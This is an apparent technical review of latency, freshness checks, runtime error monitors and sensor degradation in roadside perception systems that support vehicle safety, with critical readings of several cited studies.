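Engineers describe delay with several numbers. The mean is the average over all frames. The 99.9th percentile is the delay that 999 frames in 1,000 stay within. The observed maximum is the longest delay recorded in a test, but the true worst case may be longer. Delays well above the mean form the tail of the distribution. A camera at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so if one in a thousand is late, 108 are late each hour, or about one every 33 seconds. *Mode 0* (2026), a proposal for scheduling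 safety messages between vehicles and infrastructure, argues that meeting a 20-millisecond deadline before a crash depends on the worst-case latency, and that every extra network hop adds variability.

An average can hide very long delays. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) ran a small image-classification network 50,000 times while other programs on the same computer wrote files and filled memory. The median run took 0.83 milliseconds, but the slowest took about 98 milliseconds longer than the fastest, even though the team had reserved a processor core for the program that launches the network. A single stall of that length would raise the mean by only 0.002 milliseconds and barely change the 99.9th percentile. With a camera running at 30 frames a second, one stall in every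 50,000 frames would mean about two an hour.

The main processor normally has to start each run on the graphics processor (GPU), which does the network's calculations. When Sinha and colleagues moved this control onto the GPU, the gap between the fastest and slowest runs fell below 0.1 milliseconds for all five networks they tested.

Several networks sharing one GPU can also delay each other. They may share one for safety reasons, since one way to make perception more reliable is to run several different networks on the same image and combine their outputs by voting. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested how sharing affects timing. They found the highest rate at which each network could run alone without a late result, then ran a second copy beside it at increasing rates and counted the late results. On a data-centre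 GPU, dividing the hardware into separate partitions kept late results close to zero for a medium-sized network, but larger networks still had some late results.

Two neural networks running on a Jetson Orin Nano, a computer small enough to fit in a roadside cabinet, slowed each other down through the shared power supply, even though each had its own share of the GPU's cores. Together they brought the board close to its power limit of about 20 watts, and its clock speed repeatedly dropped to around half the maximum. Late results were much rarer when the test was repeated on a larger board with power to spare.

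Software settings can matter as much as hardware. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) describes the same scheduling problem in a different field. A neural network had to finish a computation a thousand times a second, and it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines when four other programs competed for its processor core. Giving the network real-time priority in the operating system fixed the problem. A roadside operator therefore needs to repeat timing tests after a software update, even if the neural network has not changed.

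Heat can also slow a computer, sometimes only after a while. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) reports that a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, began to slow down 14 to 17 minutes into a session and lost about 24% of its speed. A ten-minute acceptance test would have missed this. Whether a computer slows down also depends on its load. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) cites a test in which a Jetson AGX Orin in an outdoor enclosure at 40 °C slowed down under an artificial stress load but not while running a YOLOv8 detector. Shi and colleagues found no slowdown over three months on their lampposts, but average temperatures there were 20 to 29 °C, and they reported average computing times, which would not reveal occasional stalls.

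Crowded scenes also increase processing time. Some detectors first propose regions of the image that may contain an object, then examine each one, so they take longer when there are more candidates. *Lotus* (2024) describes software that manages clock speeds for such detectors on a Jetson Orin Nano. In one test it cut the standard deviation of their latency by 73% compared with the default settings, which suggests that much of the variation is avoidable. Single-stage detectors such as YOLO do nearly the same amount of work on every image, but tracking and fusion still take longer with more people, so the system may be slowest when the crossing is busiest.

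### Latency measured at the roadside

*Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments* (Yang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) contains an unusually detailed timing record, covering 839,951 messages from 14 outdoor nodes with cameras and lidar over about 100 minutes.

| Delay (ms) | Mean | 99th percentile | Longest delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing at the node | 52.1 | 59.4 | 64.2 maximum |
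| 5G link to the cloud | 28.3 | 42.1 | Under 0.01% of messages above 200 |

The two means add up to 80.4 milliseconds, and about 99% of messages arrived within 100 milliseconds. The radio delay stayed roughly constant as the number of detected objects rose, although each object added more than a kilobyte to the message. This is good evidence that ordinary roadside hardware can produce timely results most of the time.

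The test is weaker evidence about the slowest messages. Each node sent about ten messages a second, so if 1% are late, a node has one late message every ten seconds on average. Fewer than 84 messages in the whole test spent over 200 milliseconds on the radio link. If these were scattered, they would hardly matter, because the next message usually came a tenth of a second later. If 50 of them were consecutive messages from one node, a vehicle would have had no timely data from that node for about five seconds. Latency percentiles would be the same in both cases, so a latency report should also give the longest gap between usable messages.

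The measurement also ends when data reaches the cloud, so it excludes fusion, the decision, the message to the vehicle and braking. Fusion alone can add as much as 100 milliseconds, because it runs ten times a second in this system.

Shi and colleagues measured how often results reached a vehicle by a deadline. They chose 250 milliseconds for their most urgent tasks because a car at 70 km/h travels about 5 metres in that time, so 90% of a node's 50-metre view would still be ahead of it when the data arrived. Their 96.1% success rate is an average over the nodes. At the worst node, 14.5% of results arrived late or were lost on the way, which anyone responsible for the road beside it could not tell from the average.

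Shi and colleagues also base their deadline on sharing most of the view rather than on stopping. A car braking from 70 km/h at 4 m/s² needs 47 metres to stop and travels almost another 5 during the delay, so the total exceeds the 50-metre view. They intend their system to supplement the car's own sensors, so this shortfall does not make it unsafe in that role, but meeting the deadline would not show that a car could rely on the lampposts alone.

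### Checking that data is fresh

Some results will be late, so the receiver needs a way to recognise them. The usual method is a timestamp, which records when the sensor made its measurement. The receiver subtracts this from the current time to get the age of the data. *LAST-V2X* accepts a reported vehicle position if its error is no more than a fixed allowance plus the vehicle's speed multiplied by the age of the data. At 50 km/h, data that is 200 milliseconds old adds 2.8 metres to the permitted error.

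Other checks cover different failures. A sequence number counts messages. A heartbeat is a short message that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A watchdog is a timer that triggers a reaction, such as braking, unless a new message resets it in time. A checksum is a number calculated from a message's contents. The receiver recalculates it and compares the two values.

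| Check | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data age | Results that describe an old scene | Fresh results that are wrong |
| Sequence number | Lost, repeated or reordered messages | A constant delay |
| Heartbeat | A crashed program or broken link | A stuck detector, if another part of the program sends the heartbeat |
| Watchdog | No message within the time limit | Wrong results that arrive on time |
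| Checksum | Accidental changes to a message | Errors already present when the sender calculated it |

A watchdog can confirm that output arrived, but not that it was correct. It will not report a fault if a detector sends an empty list of objects every 100 milliseconds while a person is standing in the road.

If software timestamps an image when it leaves a queue instead of at exposure, the recorded data age omits the time spent in the queue. Fusion can also make data appear newer than it is. *Ufil* (2026) describes a roadside system that carries sensor timestamps through to its fused list of objects. The paper reports a median latency below 100 milliseconds in simulation and on a small-scale testbed, with occasional outliers when messages arrived in bursts. Each list carries the time of the most recent measurement that contributed to it, so a list that appears 80 milliseconds old could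 include a pedestrian last detected half a second ago by the only sensor that could see them. Giving each object its own timestamp would avoid this.

Prediction can also make old data look current. Yang and colleagues use a Kalman filter to move late detections forward to the present, and reduce their weight or leave them out if the delay is too long. This works well for a car at a steady speed, but less well for a child who has just changed direction. The receiver needs the time a sensor last observed the object as well as the filter's estimate of its current position.

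VDA's parking specification combines several checks in one message. The infrastructure repeatedly sends the car a driving permission with an expiry time, and the car makes an emergency stop if the permission will run out before the car next checks it. It also stops if the expiry time is more than one second ahead, which may mean the two clocks disagree. The message's checksum includes a code for the individual car, so a permission meant for another car fails the check.

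VDA assigns ASIL B to stopping when a permission expires, but only QM to the requirement that the car process permissions within 200 milliseconds. The lower rating makes sense because a car that processes permissions too slowly will stop unnecessarily, which reduces availability but does not allow it to continue on old information. The design works only if stopping is safe at that location and the expiry time counts from the sensor measurement. If it counted from the moment of sending, a scene that had waited two seconds in a queue could still produce a valid permission.

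### What timing analysis can bound

Worst-case timing analysis is meant to give a time limit that no run can exceed. On a simple processor, an analyst can find the longest path through the program and add up the time it takes. This is much harder on a GPU, because manufacturers do not fully disclose how the hardware schedules work and shares memory. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) calculates worst-case completion times for GPU tasks made up of many small, interdependent programs, and improves on earlier methods by up to 33%. It also notes that undisclosed hardware behaviour makes such limits more pessimistic. According to *DARIS* (2025), methods based on worst-case times often produce overly pessimistic estimates or reduce throughput. Its own scheduler is only soft real-time, meaning that it is designed to meet deadlines but does not guarantee that it will.

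A pessimistic limit is safe but uses up much of the delay budget. If an analyst could prove only that a 25-millisecond network always finishes within 300 milliseconds, that limit would take up almost half of the depot van's 0.65 seconds. The limit also holds only under certain assumptions, such as a known set of programs and a fixed clock speed, and an overheating board does not keep its clock speed fixed.

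The later steps are easier to bound because a designer can cap the number of objects that the tracker handles. But the cap creates a hazard, because a tracker limited to 100 objects will ignore any others, which may include a pedestrian.

Testing cannot replace a calculated limit, although it is often all that is available. Martín and colleagues accepted a network's maximum rate after three batches of 1,000 runs without a late result. That test would miss a stall that occurs at random once in 50,000 runs about 94% of the time. Sinha and colleagues measured a complete camera-to-display system with a light in front of the camera and a light sensor on the screen. Their design reduced the longest observed delay from 35 milliseconds with a conventional set-up to 13.4 milliseconds, which is a large improvement but not a calculated limit. When they ran five processing loops on the same GPU instead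 of one, the slowest runs became slower, so interference inside the GPU remained.

The reaction to a late result is easier to bound than the lateness itself. A small processor in the vehicle can check an expiry time by comparing two numbers, and conventional analysis can establish how long that takes. For the depot van at 15 mph, suppose that each permission expires 0.4 seconds after the sensor measurement and the brakes reach full force within another 0.25 seconds. If the permissions stop coming, the van will stop within 10 metres of where it was at the last measurement, however long the GPU takes to process the next frame.

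## Runtime monitors for the neural network

A runtime monitor is a component that checks the perception system during operation and raises an alarm when the rest of the system should not rely on its output. It is needed to catch errors such as a detector missing a person, which timing checks cannot reveal.

Engineering monitors can usually check a measurement against a reference, as a boiler monitor does when it compares pressure with a limit. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that a perception monitor has no such reference, because nothing on site records whether a person is actually there. It has to rely on indirect signs of error, such as disagreement between two detectors, physically impossible movement, an object that vanishes between frames, or unusual activity inside the network.

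Little of the evidence on runtime monitors comes from roadside sensors. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) list 16 monitoring methods and the data used to test each. The tests used handwritten digits, everyday photographs, traffic signs, and recordings or simulations of driving, but no data from roadside sensors.

### Tests on the input

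The simplest monitors check the operating conditions before the network runs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the ranges for a normal approach, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees. Engineers can read and verify rules like this. A roadside version might check the visibility reported by a weather station. But these conditions are easy to get wrong. In a public set of training images, 36% fell outside the conditions the team had defined.

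Their second monitor looks for unfamiliar images, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. It calculates four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The team fitted a statistical distribution to each property over the training images and marked off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor raises an alarm if any of the four properties falls in its extremes, which could happen because of fog, glare or a blurred lens. But four tests that each exclude 1% of ordinary images can together reject up to 4% of them.

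A test on the whole image is poor at finding a small problem. A person in dark overalls 40 metres away covers so few pixels that they hardly change the average brightness. Some monitors use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, to recognise unfamiliar content. They treat a poor reconstruction as a warning. But unfamiliarity is only loosely related to error. Dario and colleagues note that networks often work on images unlike their training data and sometimes fail on images very similar to it.

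Fixed cameras should make these tests more sensitive, since a designer can set separate ranges for each site, season and hour. A brightness that is normal across thousands of roads may be very unusual for one crossing at noon.

### Monitors of internal activations

A network calculates its output in layers, and the numbers each layer produces are called activations. An activation monitor compares them with values recorded on known data, on the theory that unusual activations accompany unreliable results. Cheng and colleagues describe several ways to make the comparison.

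One method reduces each neuron to on or off, depending on whether its value exceeds a threshold, and stores every on/off pattern that the training images produce. The monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern in more than a set number of neurons. Another method, the box monitor, stores each neuron's lowest and highest values across the training images and raises an alarm when a value falls outside that range.

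A single box can accept unusual combinations of values because it checks each neuron's range separately. If two neurons always rise and fall together in training, for example, the box would still accept a high value on one and a low value on the other, as long as each is within its own range. Designers can replace the large box with several small ones around clusters of training examples. They can also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a combination of values lies from the average while accounting for the usual correlations between neurons.

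Dario and colleagues' third check was a box monitor. They built it only from the activations behind correct detections, with one set of values for each bounding box the network drew. The monitor can expose a badly placed box but not a missed object, which has no box to examine. This limit matters less in their application, because every valid image contains exactly one runway, so an empty output must be wrong. At a pedestrian crossing, an empty output doesn't by itself indicate a missed object, because it is usually correct.

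*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors the whole frame for missed objects. The detector it monitors, CenterPoint, finds road users in lidar scans from a car. The best-performing version of TRIM calculates the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of the activations in each of 384 channels from the detector's early and middle layers. A small second network takes these 1,920 numbers from each of the last four frames and estimates the chance that the detector has missed something. The team counted a frame as containing an error if any labelled road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car had no matching detection within 3 metres. By this definition, 918 of the 6,019 test frames (15%) contained an error.

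| Error frames caught | Good frames with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

Using four frames helped, since a version limited to one frame raised false alarms on 81.8% of good frames at the 95% setting. But the four-frame version still gives an alarm on almost four frames in five at that setting. The table implies that an alarm raises the chance that the frame contains an error from 15% to only 18%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, lowering the chance to about 4%, but it occurs on only a fifth of frames. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a lightweight supervisory signal and do not recommend it as a safety mechanism on its own, which seems right. Its second network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so it would add very little delay.

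### Confidence, uncertainty and conformal prediction

Detectors already attach a confidence score to each detection, and the simplest monitor rejects detections with low scores. A detection with a score of 0.95 is not guaranteed to be right 95% of the time, even though a function called softmax scales the scores to add up to one, as probabilities do. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with scores between 0.95 and 1.

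Several methods are meant to give a more reliable estimate of the network's uncertainty. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before softmax, which brings extreme scores closer together and makes a useful cut-off easier to find. Entropy measures how widely the scores are spread over the classes. An ensemble runs several separately trained networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off, which takes extra computing time for each frame.

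These methods are better suited to catching wrong labels than missed people, since a person the network has overlooked may have no score. In the TRIM tests, an alarm based on the detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, and that a crowded frame is likely to include at least one object that the detector identifies with high confidence. The busiest scenes would then get the highest scores, even when the detector had missed something in them.

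Conformal prediction bounds a neural network's error with a guaranteed probability and requires no knowledge of how the network works internally. Suppose an engineer takes 999 detected pedestrians whose true positions are known, measures the error in each detected position, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 950th error is 0.6 metres, a circle of radius 0.6 metres around each new detection will contain the pedestrian's true position at least 95% of the time. In general, with n calibration examples and a permitted failure rate α, the engineer uses the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

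The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that the new error is equally likely to fall at any rank among the old ones. Calibration data collected in June does not meet that condition for snow in December. A set of 999 consecutive frames of the same five people does not meet it either, and contains far less information than images of 999 separate pedestrians. The 95% is also an average over all cases, so the other 5% could include every wheelchair user.

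In this example, the guarantee covers only people the network has detected. An engineer could instead calibrate the confidence threshold so that 95% of all labelled pedestrians score above it. But if the network gives some of them scores near zero, the threshold has to be so low that it lets through many false detections.

### Predicting accuracy from past failures

Another approach is to train a second network on examples of the detector's successes and failures. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, trace this idea to work on human pose estimation that predates deep learning. Later versions predict a detector's mean average precision over a sliding window of images, or whether its precision on a single image will fall below a set value. A falling average can warn that fog has made the detector unreliable, but it gives little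 information about one missed person in an otherwise good scene.

The survey also describes a mobile robot that used data from earlier visits to a place to estimate how well its pedestrian detector would work there, and allowed or refused autonomous driving based on that estimate. This approach suits a fixed sensor, which stays in one place and could build a separate record for each lane, hour and type of weather. However, the record needs ground truth from the site and goes out of date if the camera moves or a tree grows in front of it.

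Collecting examples of rare failures also takes a lot of labelled data. If a detector makes one dangerous miss in 10,000 frames, a team that wants 1,000 examples needs about 10 million labelled frames, or 278 hours of video at 10 frames a second. Developers can use staged or simulated failures instead, but the predictor is then trained only on failures they thought of.

### Consistency rules over time

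Some checks need no training examples, because they follow from how objects behave. A pedestrian does not vanish from the middle of a road in a tenth of a second. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a tool that checks a detector's output against rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. In slightly simplified notation, one of their rules is

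∀a: (P(a) > 0.8 ∧ inside(a)) ⇒ previous(∃b: b = a ∧ P(b) > 0.7).

Here P is the detector's confidence in an object, and "inside" means that the object is well away from the edges of the image. If the detector reports an inside object with confidence above 0.8, the rule requires that it also reported that object in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. The "inside" condition prevents an alarm each time somebody walks into view. A second rule requires an object's bounding boxes in successive frames to overlap by at least 30%.

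The first rule reveals a miss only after the detector has found the person. If the detector misses a cyclist for two seconds and then finds them in mid-road, the alarm comes at the end of those two seconds. A cyclist the detector never finds breaks no rule, and neither does a frozen output. False alarms can also occur, for example when a child steps out from behind a parked van and appears in the middle of the image, or when the tracker gives an old object a new number and so appears to have found a new one.

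The team ran PerceMon in a driving simulator. Checking the first rule took 14 microseconds with five objects in view and 540 microseconds with ten. Both times are very short, but the increase suggests that a designer should test the monitor with the largest number of objects that could be in view at once at the site.

A related method stores the range of object sizes that appear in each region of the image and raises an alarm when a detection falls outside it. This could work particularly well with a fixed camera, because the geometry of the site largely determines how tall a person looks at each point. A box half that height may be a child, so the range has to be wide. Like the box monitor, this method can check only what the detector has reported.

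### Locating a fault with diagnostic graphs

A single failed test usually has several possible causes. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, combine many tests in a diagnostic graph. The graph has a node for each test and for each failure mode, which is a way that a component or its output can fail. Lines join each test to the failure modes it can detect. The pattern of passes and fails is called the syndrome, and the simplest of their algorithms looks for the smallest set of failure modes that could have produced it.

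Suppose three networks, A, B and C, process the same image, and a test compares the outputs of each pair. If only A misses a person, the A–B and A–C tests fail and the B–C test passes. Assuming only one network is wrong, these results identify it as A. With only two networks, a failed test would show that they disagree but not which was wrong.

A graph is κ-diagnosable if the tests always identify the active failure modes correctly, provided there are no more than κ of them. For N failure modes, Antonante and colleagues give conditions that are enough to ensure this:

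- κ is at most (N − 1)/2.
- Every failure mode takes part in at least κ tests.
- For each whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, any group of N − 2κ + q failure modes shares tests with more than q failure modes outside the group.

The three networks meet these conditions for κ = 1. The result also requires each test to compare exactly two failure modes, pass when neither is active, and fail when exactly one is. The test may pass or fail when both are active, since two networks that make the same mistake will agree.

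The limit of κ faults is therefore important. If A and B both miss a person whom C detects, the test comparing A and B passes and the two tests involving C fail. The explanation with the fewest faults is then that C is faulty, although C was the only network that was right.

The team applied the method in a simulator to Apollo, an open-source driving system, using 18 tests that compared the outputs of its camera, lidar, radar and fusion software. The graph would identify up to five simultaneous faults with perfect tests, three with tests that can pass when both failure modes are active, and none with tests that can pass despite any fault. The team describes this last kind of test as the easiest to build. Its own test for missed objects is of this kind because it only compares the number of objects in two lists, so it can pass when a detector misses a pedestrian and reports an object that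 isn't there.

A probabilistic version, which learns from labelled runs how often each test is wrong, was the most accurate at identifying faults, at about 93%. But high accuracy is easier to reach because most possible faults are absent at any moment. In the team's more detailed results, the same algorithm found 67% of the faults that occurred, and 85% of the faults it reported were real. In one simulated run, the radar detected a deer crossing the road but the camera did not, and this mismatch correctly raised an alarm. As the car got closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and the camera and lidar both missed it, so the alarm stopped for a few metres.

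### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that catches most errors can still give mostly false alarms, because dangerous errors are rare. For example, a detector might process 10 frames a second and make one dangerous miss in every 10,000 frames, with a monitor that catches 95% of those misses and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other frames. In an hour, or 36,000 frames, the monitor would on average catch about 3.4 of the 3.6 dangerous misses and raise about 360 false alarms.

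| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous miss | 3.42 | 0.18 | 3.6 |
| No dangerous miss | 360 | 35,636 | 35,996 |

The monitor raises a false alarm about every ten seconds, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. The monitor in this example is far better than TRIM, which gave false alarms on 75.9% of good frames to catch 95% of errors, although TRIM's definition of an error is much broader.

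The remaining misses are also too frequent for a safety function. If each one counted as a dangerous failure, a rate of 0.18 per hour would be 18,000 times the SIL 1 limit of one per 100,000 hours.

The table counts frames, and successive frames are strongly correlated. The 3.6 missed frames an hour could be isolated misses that a tracker fills in easily, or they could come from a single person whom the detector misses for 36 frames in a row once every ten hours, which is much more dangerous. False alarms also cluster. If low sun sets off the monitor for two seconds at a time, the 360 alarms become 18 episodes an hour, which is easier for an operator to tolerate but still too many for a system that stops traffic each time.

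Clustering doesn't necessarily increase the share of alarms that are real. If dangerous misses and false alarms last equally long, the share stays below one in a hundred. If the misses last longer than the false alarms, the share falls, because the same number of missed frames makes up fewer episodes.

Designers often require several alarms in a row before the system reacts. If frames were independent, requiring three would cut the chance of a false alarm from one in 100 to one in a million. It would hardly help with glare that lasts two seconds, because the glare can cause false alarms in many consecutive frames. It would also delay the reaction by two frames, or 0.2 seconds, during which the depot van travels 1.3 metres at 15 mph.

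Correlation affects the 95% figure too. If the monitor fails on the same 5% of people throughout an encounter, it is no more likely to raise an alarm when the network misses one of them for longer. An evaluation should therefore count whole encounters and record in how many the monitor raised an alarm in time to stop the vehicle.

### Safety gain and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose a way to set a monitor's benefits against its costs. Each of n test cases gets a safety score S and a mission score M, which measures how well the system does its job. The safety gain SG and availability cost AC are

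SG = (1/n) Σ (S with monitor − S without monitor),

AC = (1/n) Σ (M without monitor − M with monitor).

A third measure, residual hazard, is the average gap between the safety score with the monitor and the score a perfect detector would get. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored detector, so their total should be the same for every monitor tested on the same cases.

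In the simplest scoring, an error without an alarm gets a safety score of 0, a false alarm gets a mission score of 0, and everything else gets 1. Safety gain is then the share of all frames in which the monitor catches an error, and availability cost is the share in which it raises a false alarm. For the monitor in the table above, these values are 0.000095 and 0.01. This scoring assumes that every alarm makes the system safe and that a correct alarm does not reduce availability, but a motorway operator would dispute both assumptions. The formulas allow other scores, including a negative safety effect for an unnecessary stop.

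In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) used these measures to test a monitor whose decisions people can read. Its inputs are the weather, the type of road, the time of day and several measures of image quality, such as brightness and contrast. During training, it groups similar conditions around typical examples and learns a rule for each group that predicts whether the detector will be reliable in those conditions. The rules are "fuzzy" because an image can belong to several groups to different degrees.

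The images came from BDD100K, a public dataset of images taken from cars, and the detector was a version of YOLOv5. The team trained the monitor on 6,127 images and kept 2,626 for validation. The monitor formed ten groups and marked two as unreliable, one of which was dark city streets on clear nights. The team compared the monitor with other classifiers given the same information and with a monitor that raised alarms at random. The first comparison counted any missed object as an error, while the second counted only hazardous misses, defined as missed cars in a marked region ahead.

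| Monitor | Gain, any miss | Cost, any miss | Gain, hazardous | Cost, hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.0000 | 0.032 |

According to the abstract, the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than other monitors do while maintaining availability. The table supports the availability claim but not the safety claim. On hazardous misses, the fuzzy monitor's safety gain was zero. The published fractions are consistent with 84 alarms in 2,626 images, with 46 on images where the detector had missed something and none on the 13 images with a hazardous miss. The neural-network monitor caught most of the hazardous misses, but only by raising false alarms on 77% of images.

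Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little left to gain because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. That may explain a small gain, but hazardous misses remained and the monitor found none of them. There were also too few hazardous misses to rank the monitors reliably. The gain and residual hazard add up to different totals in different rows, which suggests that the team did not test every monitor on the same images.

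The random monitor had the highest safety gain in the first comparison simply because it raised so many alarms. Any report of a safety gain therefore needs to include the availability cost and a baseline from a random monitor that raises the same number of alarms. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, cites studies that test monitors more directly by running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then counting the accidents it prevented and the unnecessary interventions.

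### Shared blind spots

A more basic objection to monitoring one learned system with another is that both may fail on the same inputs. If the detector misses wheelchair users because its training images contained too few of them, a monitor trained on similar images may treat the same scene as normal. Antonante and colleagues similarly note that two classifiers trained on similar data can agree on a wrong label.

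Gaps shared by the network's and the monitor's training sets can greatly reduce the monitor's performance. Suppose that one in ten dangerous misses involves a kind of road user absent from both sets, and that the monitor catches none of these but 95% of the rest. It then catches 85.5% overall, and 14.5% of misses get through instead of 5%. Testing the monitor on data that also lacks this kind of road user would still give a catch rate of 95%.

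This objection applies most strongly to accuracy predictors, which learn from known failures. It applies less to monitors for unfamiliar inputs, which check for inputs unlike the training data and so need no examples of wheelchairs. But a wheelchair has to change the measured properties enough to stand out, and in a simple test of image brightness it won't. Consistency rules don't depend on training data, but they only work if the detector finds the person at some point.

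One response is to use knowledge from outside the detector. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data, to predict when a detector has missed a person even though the detector's internal activations look normal. A foundation model has probably learned from many more pictures of wheelchairs than a roadside detector has, but it may have its own gaps, and fewer people can inspect its training data.

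A monitor can also use a simpler method than the detector. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) argues that checking a list of objects is easier than producing it. The paper's lidar monitor for cars starts with a geometric filter that keeps anything standing clearly above the road surface. Learned filters help with ambiguous points, but they can only add possible obstacles. Gaps in their training data could cause extra alarms or leave out an ambiguous object, but could not remove an object that the geometric filter has kept. The team reports that the monitor misses under 0.2% of objects, with false alarms below 2%.

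A monitor can be useful even if it is only partly independent of the detector. One that shares half the detector's blind spots still catches some failures in the other half. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single method covers every risk, so designers should combine several. Claiming credit for the combination is difficult because, as in the depot calculation, multiplying the miss rates is valid only with evidence that the failures are independent.

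Results from cars cannot provide this evidence for a roadside sensor. Guerin and colleagues warn that a monitor's results apply only to the detector and operating conditions tested. A fixed camera has a steadier background, a different viewing angle and more small, distant pedestrians, so the same monitor could do better or worse there. A useful on-site test would be to leave a category of road user, such as wheelchair users, out of the training data for both the detector and the monitor, then stage crossings by people in it and count how many of the detector's misses the monitor catches.

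## Finding sensor faults and slow degradation

A roadside sensor can pass every acceptance test and then get worse for years. Monitors inside a neural network check one frame or one encounter at a time, and a lens that gathers dirt over six months changes too little between frames to stand out. An operator has to compare the sensor's output with its past output or with an outside reference to find such changes.

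*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by whether they originate in hardware, the environment, calibration, software or a combination of these. The review is about vehicles, but most of the causes also apply to a sensor on a pole. *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber, 2020) divides fault handling into detecting that something is wrong, isolating the faulty part, identifying the kind of fault and recovering from it. Most checks available to a roadside operator are much better at detecting a fault than at isolating it.

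### What changes over the years

Most devices run a self-test, which typically checks supply voltage, temperature, memory and whether frames are arriving.

| Change | Effect on detection | What a self-test may detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt, salt or ice on the cover | Shorter range, blurred image | Near-total blockage | A thin film or a small patch |
| Condensation | Blur or blindness for a few hours | Humidity, if the housing has a sensor for it | Short episodes on the outside of the cover |
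| Pole or bracket movement | Objects reported in the wrong place | Tilt, if the device measures it | Rotation about the vertical axis |
| Lost calibration | Wrong positions, poor fusion | A missing or corrupted file | A valid file that no longer matches the sensor |
| New foliage or buildings | Hidden stretches of road | Usually nothing | The whole hidden area |
| Ageing parts | Shorter range, more noise, dead pixels | A failed laser or motor | Gradual loss of power or sensitivity |
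| New traffic or vehicle types | More misses among unfamiliar road users | Nothing | All of it |

*An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* describes an extreme case of dirt, in which a car's front lidar was almost blind after one day of off-road driving through puddles. In a later controlled test, a full covering of mud cut the number of points returned from a square target 1.5 metres wide by up to 99.9%, and their intensity by up to 95.1%. A self-test that counts returns should detect a loss of that size.

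Partial dirt is harder to detect. For *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (2025), Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues mounted two cameras, five radars and four lidars on a car and simulated scratches, grime, tree sap and improper repairs. Road grime and improper repairs significantly reduced range and the number of points. In some tests, though, the readings became less uncertain, probably because the degradation filtered out all but the strongest signals. A self-test that looks for noisy readings could therefore rate a degraded sensor above a clean one.

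Pedestrians often produce those weak signals. Roadside lidars usually stand more than 5 metres up, so their points are spread more thinly over the road than those from a car's lidar, according to *Object Detection Based on Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Driving Automation*. If a lorry returns 400 points and a distant pedestrian returns eight, a film that removes three-quarters of the points leaves the lorry with 100 and the pedestrian with two.

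It is unclear how well lidars and cameras can detect dirt on themselves, according to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021). Several manufacturers told Stowe and colleagues that their driver-assistance systems switch off when a health check finds degraded performance, and the team's limited vehicle tests supported this, particularly for collision warning and emergency braking. Switching off is reasonable in a car whose driver is still responsible for driving, but a roadside system that does the same needs some other protection for the people who were relying on it.

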